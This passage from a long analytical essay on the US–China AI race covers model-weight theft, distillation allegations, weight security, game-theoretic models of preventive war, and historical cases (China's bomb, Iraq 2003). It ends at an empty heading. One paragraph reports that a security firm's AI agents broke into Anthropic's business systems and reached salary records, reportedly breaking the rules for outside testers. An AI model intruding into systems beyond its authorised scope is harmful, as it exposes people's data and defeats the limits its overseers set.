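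The theft seems to have had little effect on the race. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. A defence lawyer has an incentive to play down the theft, but the judge also called the operation "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is very different from that of Fuchs, who reported to Soviet intelligence for years. But courts see only the people who get caught, and a competent intelligence service would try to keep its agents from being caught.

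The distillation campaigns are still allegations, but they would be on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic said it had traced part of the activity to Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff there. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers.

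Reuters' review of Chinese documents supports the claim that Chinese organisations train models on answers from American ones, but it does not show whether these three companies used fraudulent accounts as Anthropic describes. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to companies breaking its terms of service and its ban on users in China. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

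Another reply, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, objects that Americans have begun to say that China as a whole makes progress by stealing, when only three of its many AI companies have been accused. Its writer had visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the accused. The correction is fair, but it matters more for the companies' reputations than for the balance of power, because if one Chinese company gets a strong model by distillation and publishes the weights, all the others can use it.

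tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a better way to judge how much all this contributes. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. They then ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A China that mostly copied would have to slow down too, while one that mostly did its own research would catch up. The gap in months looks the same in both cases, so the measurements published so far cannot tell us which is true.

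Two incidents in October 2026 added to the worry about theft, though neither is known to have exposed any weights. In one, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device would pick up plans and results, which could still help a rival decide what to work on.

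The other incident involved Cathedral, a security company whose AI agents broke into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's rules for outside testers, which Cathedral disputes.

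### How well do developers guard the weights?

In the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each could stop. The first level keeps out amateurs, and the third keeps out criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand their top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

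A government that believed its survival depended on AI would presumably give the theft top priority, so only RAND's fifth level of security would be enough. Developers have aimed lower. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced new measures to protect its weights, but its policy did not require them to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, which puts the requirement at roughly the third level. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

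## Does theft give the leader a reason to strike?

A leader that cannot keep a determined foreign state from stealing its technology should expect theft to shrink its lead. That prospect may reassure the follower, but it gives the leader a motive for preventive war. The motive matters only if the leader discovers the theft in time and a strike could undo it.

### The leader's side of the inequality

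Suppose a leader would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.8, war reduces its payoff by c = 0.2 in each period, and d is 0.9 as before. Attacking is worth (0.8 - 0.2)/0.1 = 6. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9(p2 - 0.2)/0.1, where p2 is the leader's chance of winning a later war.

If the follower relies on its own research and gains slowly, p2 might be 0.76. Waiting is then worth 6.04, just enough for the leader to keep the peace. But if the follower's spies are about to steal the whole technology, p2 might be 0.5, which lowers the value of waiting to 3.7, and the leader attacks.

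These figures rest on the assumption that war is final. A follower that still has what it stole can rebuild, so a strike may only postpone the leader's loss. If the strike secures the lead for a single period, the leader gets 0.6 in that period and 0.3 in each later one, which is worth 3.3 today. Waiting is worth 3.7, so the leader has no reason to strike. A strike must secure the lead for at least three periods to be worth more than waiting.

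| What the leader expects | Value of attacking | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion (p2 = 0.76) | 6 | 6.04 |
| Theft (p2 = 0.5), war is final | 6 | 3.7 |
| Theft, strike holds for one period | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Theft, strike holds for two periods | 3.57 | 3.7 |
| Theft, strike holds for three periods | 3.81 | 3.7 |

If war is final, the leader can have a reason to strike without being sure that the theft will happen. Suppose that without theft it would keep its whole advantage, so p2 would stay at 0.8 and waiting would be worth 6.4. If thieves succeed with probability q and cut p2 to 0.5, waiting is worth 6.4 - 2.7q on average, which falls below 6 once q passes about 15 percent. The follower in the earlier example had to be about 89 percent sure of its spies before it would give up attacking. The two examples describe different moments, before and after the leader has finished, so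 the exact gap means little. But it may well take a much smaller chance of successful theft to alarm the leader than to reassure the follower.

As before, making war more destructive does little to deter the declining state from attacking if its rival keeps everything that avoiding war saves. With c at 0.6, attacking is worth 2 and waiting only 1. In Powell's version, a very patient leader facing the same fall of 30 points would not attack if war destroyed more than about 23 percent of what the two sides could have shared. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than that. Powell's version is probably more accurate here, because a follower that has only caught up cannot dictate terms.

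### Bombing does not destroy stolen knowledge

How long a strike would delay the follower depends on what it has left afterwards. The follower would almost certainly still have the stolen files. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, since developers run several instances of a model at once and save it repeatedly. Nobody has yet found a way to verify that a developer has deleted its weights.

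The paper concludes that if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments will have to monitor the developer's computers to make sure nobody is running it, and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out, though even that may not be enough. A leader that wanted to undo a theft would face much the same task in a hostile country. A single air raid couldn't accomplish this, so the leader would need inspectors on the ground or the ability to keep finding and bombing the computers running the stolen model.

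Bombing works better against things that are slow to replace, such as data centres full of advanced chips. A strike on China might therefore set it back for longer than one would expect if the stolen files survived. But hacking needs few chips, so even if the strike preserved the leader's economic advantage for some years, the leader could still face the cyberattacks that had worried it.

Striking before the theft doesn't keep the technology from the follower, which can still steal it while rebuilding. The leader would also have to prevent the theft, and if it could do that, it might not need to strike.

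### Would the leader know?

The leader may not know about a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a capable thief might go unnoticed and a victim might keep quiet.

A leader that doesn't suspect theft has no extra reason to attack, as was true of the United States for most of its nuclear monopoly. A leader that has identified the spy can usually arrest him or cut off his access, which is far less drastic than war. The dangerous case is a leader that is convinced its secrets are leaking but can't find the source, because it can neither stop the theft nor trust its lead to last.

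Undetected penetration can also make a leader overconfident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems. Unlike aircraft or missiles, AI is hard to count, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. In the model, such a leader overestimates p1, which makes attacking look better than it is. If it also doesn't know that the intruders stole its technology, it overestimates p2, which makes waiting look better too. Which error matters more depends on whether the intruders can disable the leader's weapons or have only copied its research.

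Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. A leader that believes this might conclude that it should use its advantage before losing it.

### An attack to keep a monopoly or to prevent one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war over AGI. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

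The study's framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI, quotes in full:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger

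The first three correspond roughly to the fall from p1 to p2, how long a strike's effects last, and c. The fourth has no direct counterpart in the model, which assumes that a stronger rival will always exploit its strength. Real governments may not assume this. Britain let the United States overtake it partly because it did not expect the Americans to use their strength against it.

In the model, a monopolist may also be more willing to attack than a follower because it is more likely to win a war. In the examples, its attack is worth 6 and the follower's is worth 3. A cost of war of 0.4 deters the follower but not the leader, at least if the rising side keeps the savings from peace. A state that already has AGI also knows what AGI can do, while a follower trying to prevent a monopoly has to decide whether to attack based on a forecast.

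Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting advantages for the first state to develop and adopt it. These beliefs would frighten a follower, but a leader with a lasting advantage has a less obvious reason to attack. The risk of theft may give it one, because its advantage might last for decades if the rival had to do its own research but only for months if the rival could steal the results.

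Diffusion, the spread of AI through a country's economy and armed forces, affects how fast power shifts. Clark explains that if diffusion is slow, states may feel they have time to catch up, and the risk of an attack falls. Slow diffusion should also reassure a leader, because a follower that steals a model today may still need years to build it into its factories and weapons, and the leader can use that time to make further advances. If AI could change the military balance within months, a single theft would be much more alarming.

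Theft also makes a strike less effective, because the follower would still have the stolen files afterward, and it may affect whether conflict looks inevitable. A government that discovers a large theft may decide that its rival is preparing for war. But the rival may be stealing because it is afraid, and the government can't tell which is true from the theft alone.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are smaller than people expect, because enemies adapt and because AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to defeat great powers quickly. If so, theft would do little to weaken the leader's military position, and a leader who believed this would have less reason to strike.

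RAND researchers have suggested making attacks less rewarding. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If a follower did this, a strike by the leader would delay it for less time. If the leader dispersed its own data centres, it would be safer from bombs but would have more buildings and staff to guard against spies. Dispersal might therefore reduce the follower's reason to attack but increase the leader's.

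### What Washington knew about China's bomb

American officials considered a preventive strike on China in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test. The United States was far ahead of China, though the Soviet Union, Britain and France also had the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified files.

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the files show that the Pentagon drew up plans for air attacks and the CIA discussed commando raids with the government of Taiwan.

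China got its start in nuclear technology from Soviet aid, not theft. The Soviet Union had given it a research reactor, helped it plan a plutonium complex, and promised it a sample bomb. The agreement began to collapse in June 1959, and the Soviets never delivered the bomb or the key parts of the complex. It was unclear how much they had passed on by then. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told Kennedy in October 1963 that the Soviets "did not give anything to the Chinese". A year later, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and his colleague Anastas Mikoyan were telling foreign visitors that China had received the information and materials it needed for a test.

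Soviet nuclear aid to China posed the same problem for Washington as theft, because Moscow could stop the aid but couldn't take back what Chinese engineers had learned. The site near Beijing that housed the Soviet reactor later produced ten tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou needed.

American intelligence misjudged China's uranium program. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had. When a spy plane from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in March 1963, they took it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. The complex actually processed uranium for enrichment. American officials also thought the building at the Lanzhou enrichment plant had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need to make bomb material,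 but the plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

Satellite photographs of the test site at Lop Nur were more useful. In August 1964 analysts concluded that the site could be ready within two months, but they didn't expect a test before 1965 because they believed China was short of plutonium. On 15 October the CIA's scientists revised this forecast to a test within six to eight months, and China exploded a uranium bomb the next day.

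These mistakes would have mattered in a raid. In April 1964 American planners thought saboteurs from Taiwan might be able to destroy the Baotou plant. By then Lanzhou had been making bomb material for about three months, so destroying Baotou would probably not have delayed China's first test by much.

### What Washington asked of Moscow

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that Soviet support for air strikes on China might "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" by the Chinese. They considered it unrealistic to use force openly without that support, and doubted that Moscow would agree.

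In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Kennedy did not specify in the instruction what kind of action he meant, and historians disagree about whether he had a military strike in mind.

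Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained", since those who lacked them shouted the loudest. Despite the bitter quarrel between the Soviet Union and China, he could also hardly plot with the Americans against another communist state without damaging his standing among communists everywhere. Bundy had already approached Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that May, and he tried again in September 1964. Dobrynin took the Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower.

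### Why no strike came

The military options were poor. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required a great many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack. Kennedy had doubts about the proposed commando raid and asked whether Taiwan could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without losing the planes. After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, he wanted better intelligence before approving another such operation.

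Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis. In April 1964 he concluded that destroying China's known nuclear plants would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. The United States might not have found all the important targets. China would probably start again underground, with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. A strike would also make Washington look unable to accept China as a major power.

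In an earlier study, finished in October 1963, Johnson had asked what a Chinese bomb would change. He thought it would not alter "the real relations of power among the major states" for the indefinite future. American bombers and missiles could reach China, while China could not reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson saw "direct military value" for China in deterring an attack on its territory. He thought China wanted the bomb mainly for deterrence and would stay cautious once it had it. His main worry was political, that neighbouring countries might be more willing to accommodate China.

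The earlier study made the stronger case against a strike. In the example above, with each period lasting a year, a strike whose effects lasted only four or five years would still be worth more than waiting if the rival was about to catch up. If the rival was barely going to change the balance, as when p2 is 0.76, even a final victory would not be worth the war. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, made a similar point in November 1963, writing that if China was going to remain basically cautious, there would be "less incentive for us" to attack its plants.

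Bundy still found preventive action attractive and complained that the State Department was playing down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. Kennedy apparently never saw Johnson's study of those effects, and he died before Johnson finished the study of military action, so nobody knows whether they would have changed his mind. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, received summaries.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their recommendation the same day. They left open an attack on China's nuclear plants if the two countries were already fighting, and a joint operation with the Soviets if they would agree to one. Johnson was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and was anxious to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with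 China.

The outcome fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that preventive war is unlikely. It is weaker evidence of how a leader with a monopoly on AGI would act, because a few Chinese bombs threatened only a small part of America's advantage. If Robert Johnson had expected China to match American power within a year or two, he would have had to weigh the same military risks against a much greater loss.

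Even after the test, some officials thought he had underestimated what the United States stood to lose. George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than China. In the spring of 1965 naval intelligence predicted that China would be able to launch missiles from submarines within a few years. Navy Secretary Paul Nitze, whose team had rejected preventive war in NSC 68, joined other navy officials in proposing to sink the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

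## Does knowing more about a rival's programme make a strike less likely?

In 1964 American officials were sure that China was building a bomb and unsure only when it would have one, and they did not attack its plants. In 2003 they could not establish whether Iraq had a weapons programme, and the United States invaded. Iraq turned out to have none. These cases suggest that better spying can prevent wars, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) describes a model in which perfect observation always does. That result depends on the observer being able to deter its rival from arming. If it can't, a good source inside the rival's programme may reveal that little time is left to stop it, which would strengthen the case for a strike.

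### Arming as a choice

In the model of preventive war used so far, power shifts regardless of what either state does. That fits economic growth, but a state gets a bomb because its government decides to build one. Debs and Monteiro make this decision part of the model. One state, the target, chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme. The weapon takes time to build, so for a while the target has spent the money but is no stronger. During that time the other state, the observer, receives an imperfect signal of whether the programme exists and decides whether to strike. If the programme exists and the observer does not strike, the target gets its weapon and the balance of power shifts.

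Suppose first that the observer sees everything. If it would rather strike than live with the weapon, it will attack any programme before the weapon is ready. The target would then have paid for a programme and got a war instead of a weapon, so it doesn't start the programme. The observer can see this and has no reason to strike. If the observer would rather live with the weapon, the target arms and the observer doesn't strike. There is peace in both cases, however large the shift in power.

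In Fearon's model, both governments also know everything, but one still attacks because the other will grow stronger whatever it does. Here the target chooses whether to arm. It still can't make a binding promise never to arm, but the observer doesn't need one if it can see a breach in time to punish it. Debs and Monteiro therefore argue that when a shift in power comes from a decision to arm, the commitment problem leads to war only if there is also an information problem.

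Now suppose that the observer's spies often miss things. Let a finished weapon be worth 10 to the target, which spends 1 on the programme and loses 5 if attacked. Suppose also that the observer attacks only if its spies find the programme, which they do with probability s. Arming is then worth 10(1 - s) - 5s - 1 to the target, which is positive whenever s is below 0.6. If the spies would succeed half the time, arming is worth 1.5, so the target has good reason to build in secret and reveal the weapon once it is finished. The observer can work this out too, so it can't be reassured when its spies find nothing, and it may strike without firm evidence.

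### How much does silence reassure?

Suppose the observer loses 2 if it strikes and 10 if it fails to stop its rival from building a weapon. It should strike when it believes there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is building one, because a 20 percent chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 2. The observer initially puts that chance at 40 percent, and its spies never report a weapon programme that doesn't exist.

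In 100 such cases, 40 targets are arming and 60 are not. Spies who detect a programme half the time catch 20 of the 40 and find nothing in the other 80 cases. Because 20 of those 80 targets are arming, a report of nothing found lowers the probability that a target is arming only from 40 to 25 percent, and the observer still strikes. Spies who detect a programme nine times in ten miss only four, so they find nothing in 64 cases. The probability that one of those targets is arming is four in 64, or about 6 percent, and the observer does not strike.

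The mediocre spies make no difference. The observer would have attacked without them, and with them it attacks whether or not they find anything, so it hits 60 innocent targets in every 100 cases. With the better spies, it attacks only the 36 targets they catch and misses four real programmes. Once the detection rate reaches 62.5 percent, the observer no longer attacks when its spies find nothing. A government that improves its intelligence from poor to fair may therefore be no less likely to strike.

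The required rate depends on how much a strike costs:

| Cost of a strike | Suspicion at which the observer strikes | Detection rate needed for silence to prevent a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 92% |
| 1 | 10% | 83% |
| 2 | 20% | 63% |
| 4 | 40% | any |

These figures hold the observer's initial suspicion at 40 percent. In Debs and Monteiro's model, that suspicion depends on how likely the target is to arm, and the target takes the spies into account when deciding. In the earlier example, if spies would catch nine programmes in ten, arming is worth -4.5 to the target, so it would not arm. The observer would then have no reason to suspect it, and would launch neither the 36 justified strikes nor the mistaken ones.

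### Why cheap strikes hit the innocent

When the spies are poor, each side has to act partly at random. If the observer always attacked when its spies found nothing, the target would not pay for a programme, and the observer would then have no reason to attack. If the observer never attacked in that case, the target would arm. With the numbers above and spies who succeed half the time, the target arms one time in three, so the chance that it is arming when the spies find nothing is exactly 20 percent. When they find nothing, the observer attacks three times in five, just often enough to make arming no better for the target than not arming. In 100 cases, the observer attacks about 27 targets that are arming and 40 that are not.

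If the observer stands to lose half as much from a strike, it will attack when it sees a 10 percent chance that the target is arming. The target then arms less often, about 18 percent of the time. In 100 cases, the observer now attacks about 15 targets that are arming and 49 that are not. The lower loss from striking deters some programmes, but the observer also acts on weaker evidence, and more of the states it suspects are innocent.

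The least intuitive result in *Known Unknowns* is that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming. This gives one reason a very powerful state might attack a weak one on ambiguous evidence. It would lose little by striking, so it doesn't need to be very sure that its target is arming.

### Iraq in 2003

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply the model to the American invasion of 20 March 2003. They think its main purpose was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Washington expected to win easily, as it had in 1991, whereas a nuclear Iraq would have been safe from any attempt to overthrow Saddam Hussein. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could do enormous damage with conventional weapons if attacked. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because the United States had few military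 options against the country anyway.

Before the 2003 invasion, the United States had little direct knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes. UN inspectors had been absent for nearly four years when Saddam agreed in September 2002 to let them back, and their findings after they returned were ambiguous. Much of the case for war was that Iraq had not proved it had disarmed and so might be hiding something. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them.

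Debs and Monteiro argue that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because they shook the administration's confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. In the example, suppose the observer's estimate of the chance that its spies would detect an existing programme falls from 70 percent to 50. If the spies find nothing, the observer now sees a 25 percent chance that a programme exists, up from 17 percent, and it attacks even though nothing has changed in the target country.

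The attacks also made a weapon in Saddam's hands seem more dangerous, because officials worried, on flimsy intelligence, that he might pass a bomb to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a one percent chance of such a disaster as a certainty. An observer that struck at one percent, starting from a suspicion of 40 percent, would hold back only if its spies found nothing and could be relied on to catch more than 98 programmes in 100, a rate no intelligence service could promise.

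The political scientist David Lake thinks this makes the war look more rational than it was. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that both governments deluded themselves. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, he objected that American officials were not uncertain but "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons, as the Clinton administration had not been. Bargaining theory cannot explain where that belief came from.

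Lake argues that it also cannot explain why Saddam failed to reveal the truth about his weapons when war was almost certain. Saddam had spent years obscuring the truth because he wanted Iran and his own Shia population to keep fearing those weapons. Clearly proving his innocence to Washington would have shown both of them that he was weak.

Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. They conceded that the Bush administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence before it would drop its case. But they argued that Saddam's playing to several audiences can't have caused the war, because he had been doing it for more than a decade. A reader of the exchange pointed out that by "certainty" Lake meant how strongly officials believed something, while Debs and Monteiro mostly meant what the available information could establish.

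The value of spying therefore depends a good deal on how suspicious officials already are. If they began with a suspicion of 40 percent, an excellent source in Baghdad who found nothing could have brought it down to 6 percent and perhaps prevented the war. If they began at 95 percent, the same source would have left them at 66 percent, and people that convinced would probably also have decided that Saddam had fooled the source. Debs and Monteiro explain well why the United States attacked Iraq instead of North Korea, and why it did so after 2001. Lake seems closer to the truth about whether better intelligence would have prevented the war, and his opponents' concession about the standard of evidence helps his case.

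Lake also points out that the administration judged the war by whether it would remove Saddam and ignored the burden of governing Iraq afterwards. A spy in the weapons programme could not have corrected this error. If the attacker's losses from a strike are 12 rather than 2, and its losses from the rival getting the weapon are 10, even certainty that the rival is building the weapon would not justify a strike.

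In other explanations, intelligence matters even less. William Spaniel argues that imperfect information can't explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. Coe (2012) argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that the costs of arming had made peace more expensive than war, which is close to Eisenhower's worry about holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely. Coe worked in the American defence community before his doctorate, and he found that the academic explanations did not match what he had heard policy advisers say in Washington before the invasion.

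### When silence is alarming

When spies report nothing, that can be good or bad news. It was good news in the detection example because the spies would probably have noticed any programme. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models an observer that watches a nuclear programme over many periods and waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent.

The programme has an early stage and a final stage. In each period the observer may get a report that reveals the current stage. If it learns that the programme has reached the final stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the programme is still in the early stage, its estimate of the danger drops to zero. Hearing nothing is equally likely at either stage, so the estimate then rises slowly, only because the programme has had more time to advance. After enough silence, the observer may attack without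 a report.

The appendix by Bas and Coe gives a formula for estimating the chance that a rival's programme is in its final stage. Suppose that each year an early programme has a one-in-five chance of reaching the final stage, and a programme in the final stage has a three-in-ten chance of producing a weapon. An observer who hears no news should put the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 15 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 32 percent after three. The estimate levels off at 58 percent, because a programme that had reached the final stage long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now, and in the model everyone would know.

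An observer whose threshold for attacking is 30 percent would therefore attack after three years without a report, even if the programme had made no progress. A reassuring report would restart the three-year period. This gives the relationship the "roller-coaster" quality that Coe saw in American dealings with Iraq, North Korea and Iran, in which crises flare up and fade while the underlying interests stay the same.

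What better intelligence does in this model can be worked out from the same numbers. The table assumes that the observer sticks to its rule of attacking after three silent years, and shows how the contest eventually ends:

| Yearly chance of a report on the stage | Attack on an early programme | Attack on a final-stage programme | Target gets the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
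| 50% | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| 90% | under 1% | 68% | 32% |

Good intelligence nearly eliminates attacks on programmes that are still far from a weapon. But the total chance of an attack changes little, falling from 75 percent to 65 and then rising to 68 as intelligence improves. This is because the observer makes fewer mistakes but also catches more programmes at the moment when it most wants to strike.

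Good observation leads to peace in Debs and Monteiro's model but not in Bas and Coe's, because the target behaves differently. In Bas and Coe's model, the target always continues its programme unless the two sides make a deal, because investing costs it nothing extra, the observer tolerates an early programme, and there is always some chance of finishing before the observer finds out. Which model fits a real case depends largely on whether the observer is willing to attack an early programme. The United States was not willing to attack China's in 1963, and China continued it.

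Better monitoring may even encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, according to Bas and Coe. The simple game of arming and striking shows one way this could happen. If the observer has no spies, the target arms 20 percent of the time and the observer strikes 90 percent of the time. If the observer has spies who succeed half the time, the target arms 33 percent of the time. The observer is somewhat reassured when its spies find nothing, so the target can arm more often before the observer becomes suspicious enough to strike. The target stops arming altogether only when the spies succeed more than 60 percent of the time.

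News of progress can also lead to a bargain. In a later article, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the observer believes it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the observer enforces it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. A report that a rival is nearly finished is therefore the most likely to lead to an attack, but it may also lead to the best offer the rival will get.

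### When the spies find something

Knowing less about a rival's programme sometimes makes a strike less likely. American forecasts put the first Soviet bomb later than it came, which gave the United States a reason to wait. An accurate forecast would have removed that reason.

Spies also identify targets, and American planners looking at Baotou in 1964 would have benefited from a better one. In the detection example, suppose that spies with a 70 percent detection rate find no programme. Suspicion falls to 17 percent, below the 20 percent threshold, and the observer holds back. But if those spies have also mapped every site where a programme could be hidden, the observer might lose only 1 by striking, instead of 2. The threshold then falls to 10 percent, and the observer attacks despite its lower suspicion.

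An innocent state that opens its programme to inspection to reassure rivals runs the same risk. Many of the targeted programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors can confirm how a state is using its equipment today but not how it will use it in five years, which may matter more to a suspicious rival.

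### The uncertain years before AGI

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous part of the race for AGI is the long, uncertain period before anyone has it. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. She thinks such uncertainty helped cause the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. The uncertainty could be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that rivals can count.

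She proposes getting through this period quickly and openly. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress from published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs, even if the details stay secret. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would react in a crisis. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, so she suggests small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

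The case for openness is stronger than the case for speed. Moving fast shortens the period of uncertainty, which gives leaders fewer chances to misjudge each other, but it also makes the shift in power more sudden, which in Powell's model makes a bargain harder to reach. Speed would help only if both sides could see the change coming and agree on what it meant, and that is difficult when the change is rapid.

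Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors will cut corners on safety and security. He also expects much faster progress than Kreps, who puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. He thinks that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it, and governments have little time to arrange the openness she wants.

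The peace that Debs and Monteiro describe looks hard to achieve between the United States and China. It depends on the target never starting a programme because it knows the observer would see it and attack. The United States and China have both started programmes openly, and each has commercial reasons to continue whatever the other thinks. Both also have nuclear weapons, which makes a threat to attack the other's laboratories early much less believable. Their position is closer to the one Bas and Coe describe, in which everybody knows about the programme and the only uncertainty is how far it has got.

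It is difficult to learn about a rival's AI programme from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking on a rival would mean intruding deep into its military and economic secrets. Governments are unlikely to permit this, so states would have to rely on spying. Delaney thinks that a state with spies in its adversary's leading AI project would know a decent amount about the project's capabilities and plans. He expects such knowledge to matter more as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer, because public releases will then reveal less about the state of the art.

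Delaney believes that common knowledge of what each side's AI can do would probably reduce the risk of war. But he warns that a country that learns more about its adversary's progress might become more worried, and he thinks the question needs more research. One of his readers expected even superintelligence to look from outside like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses developing slowly and out of sight, so that rivals would never feel a sudden threat. If so, a well-placed spy might be the first to alarm them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* attributes the danger to one government's belief that the other is on the verge of superintelligence, and an accurate report could create that belief as easily as a mistaken one.

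## Can spying and sabotage take the place of war?

A government that learns its rival is close to a decisive weapon can secretly sabotage the programme instead of waiting or bombing it. In the model of preventive war, successful sabotage keeps p2 near p1, so the saboteur has little reason to attack while the damage lasts. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme on and off from about 2009. In June 2025 they bombed it, helped by the same kind of spying that had made the sabotage possible.

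### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

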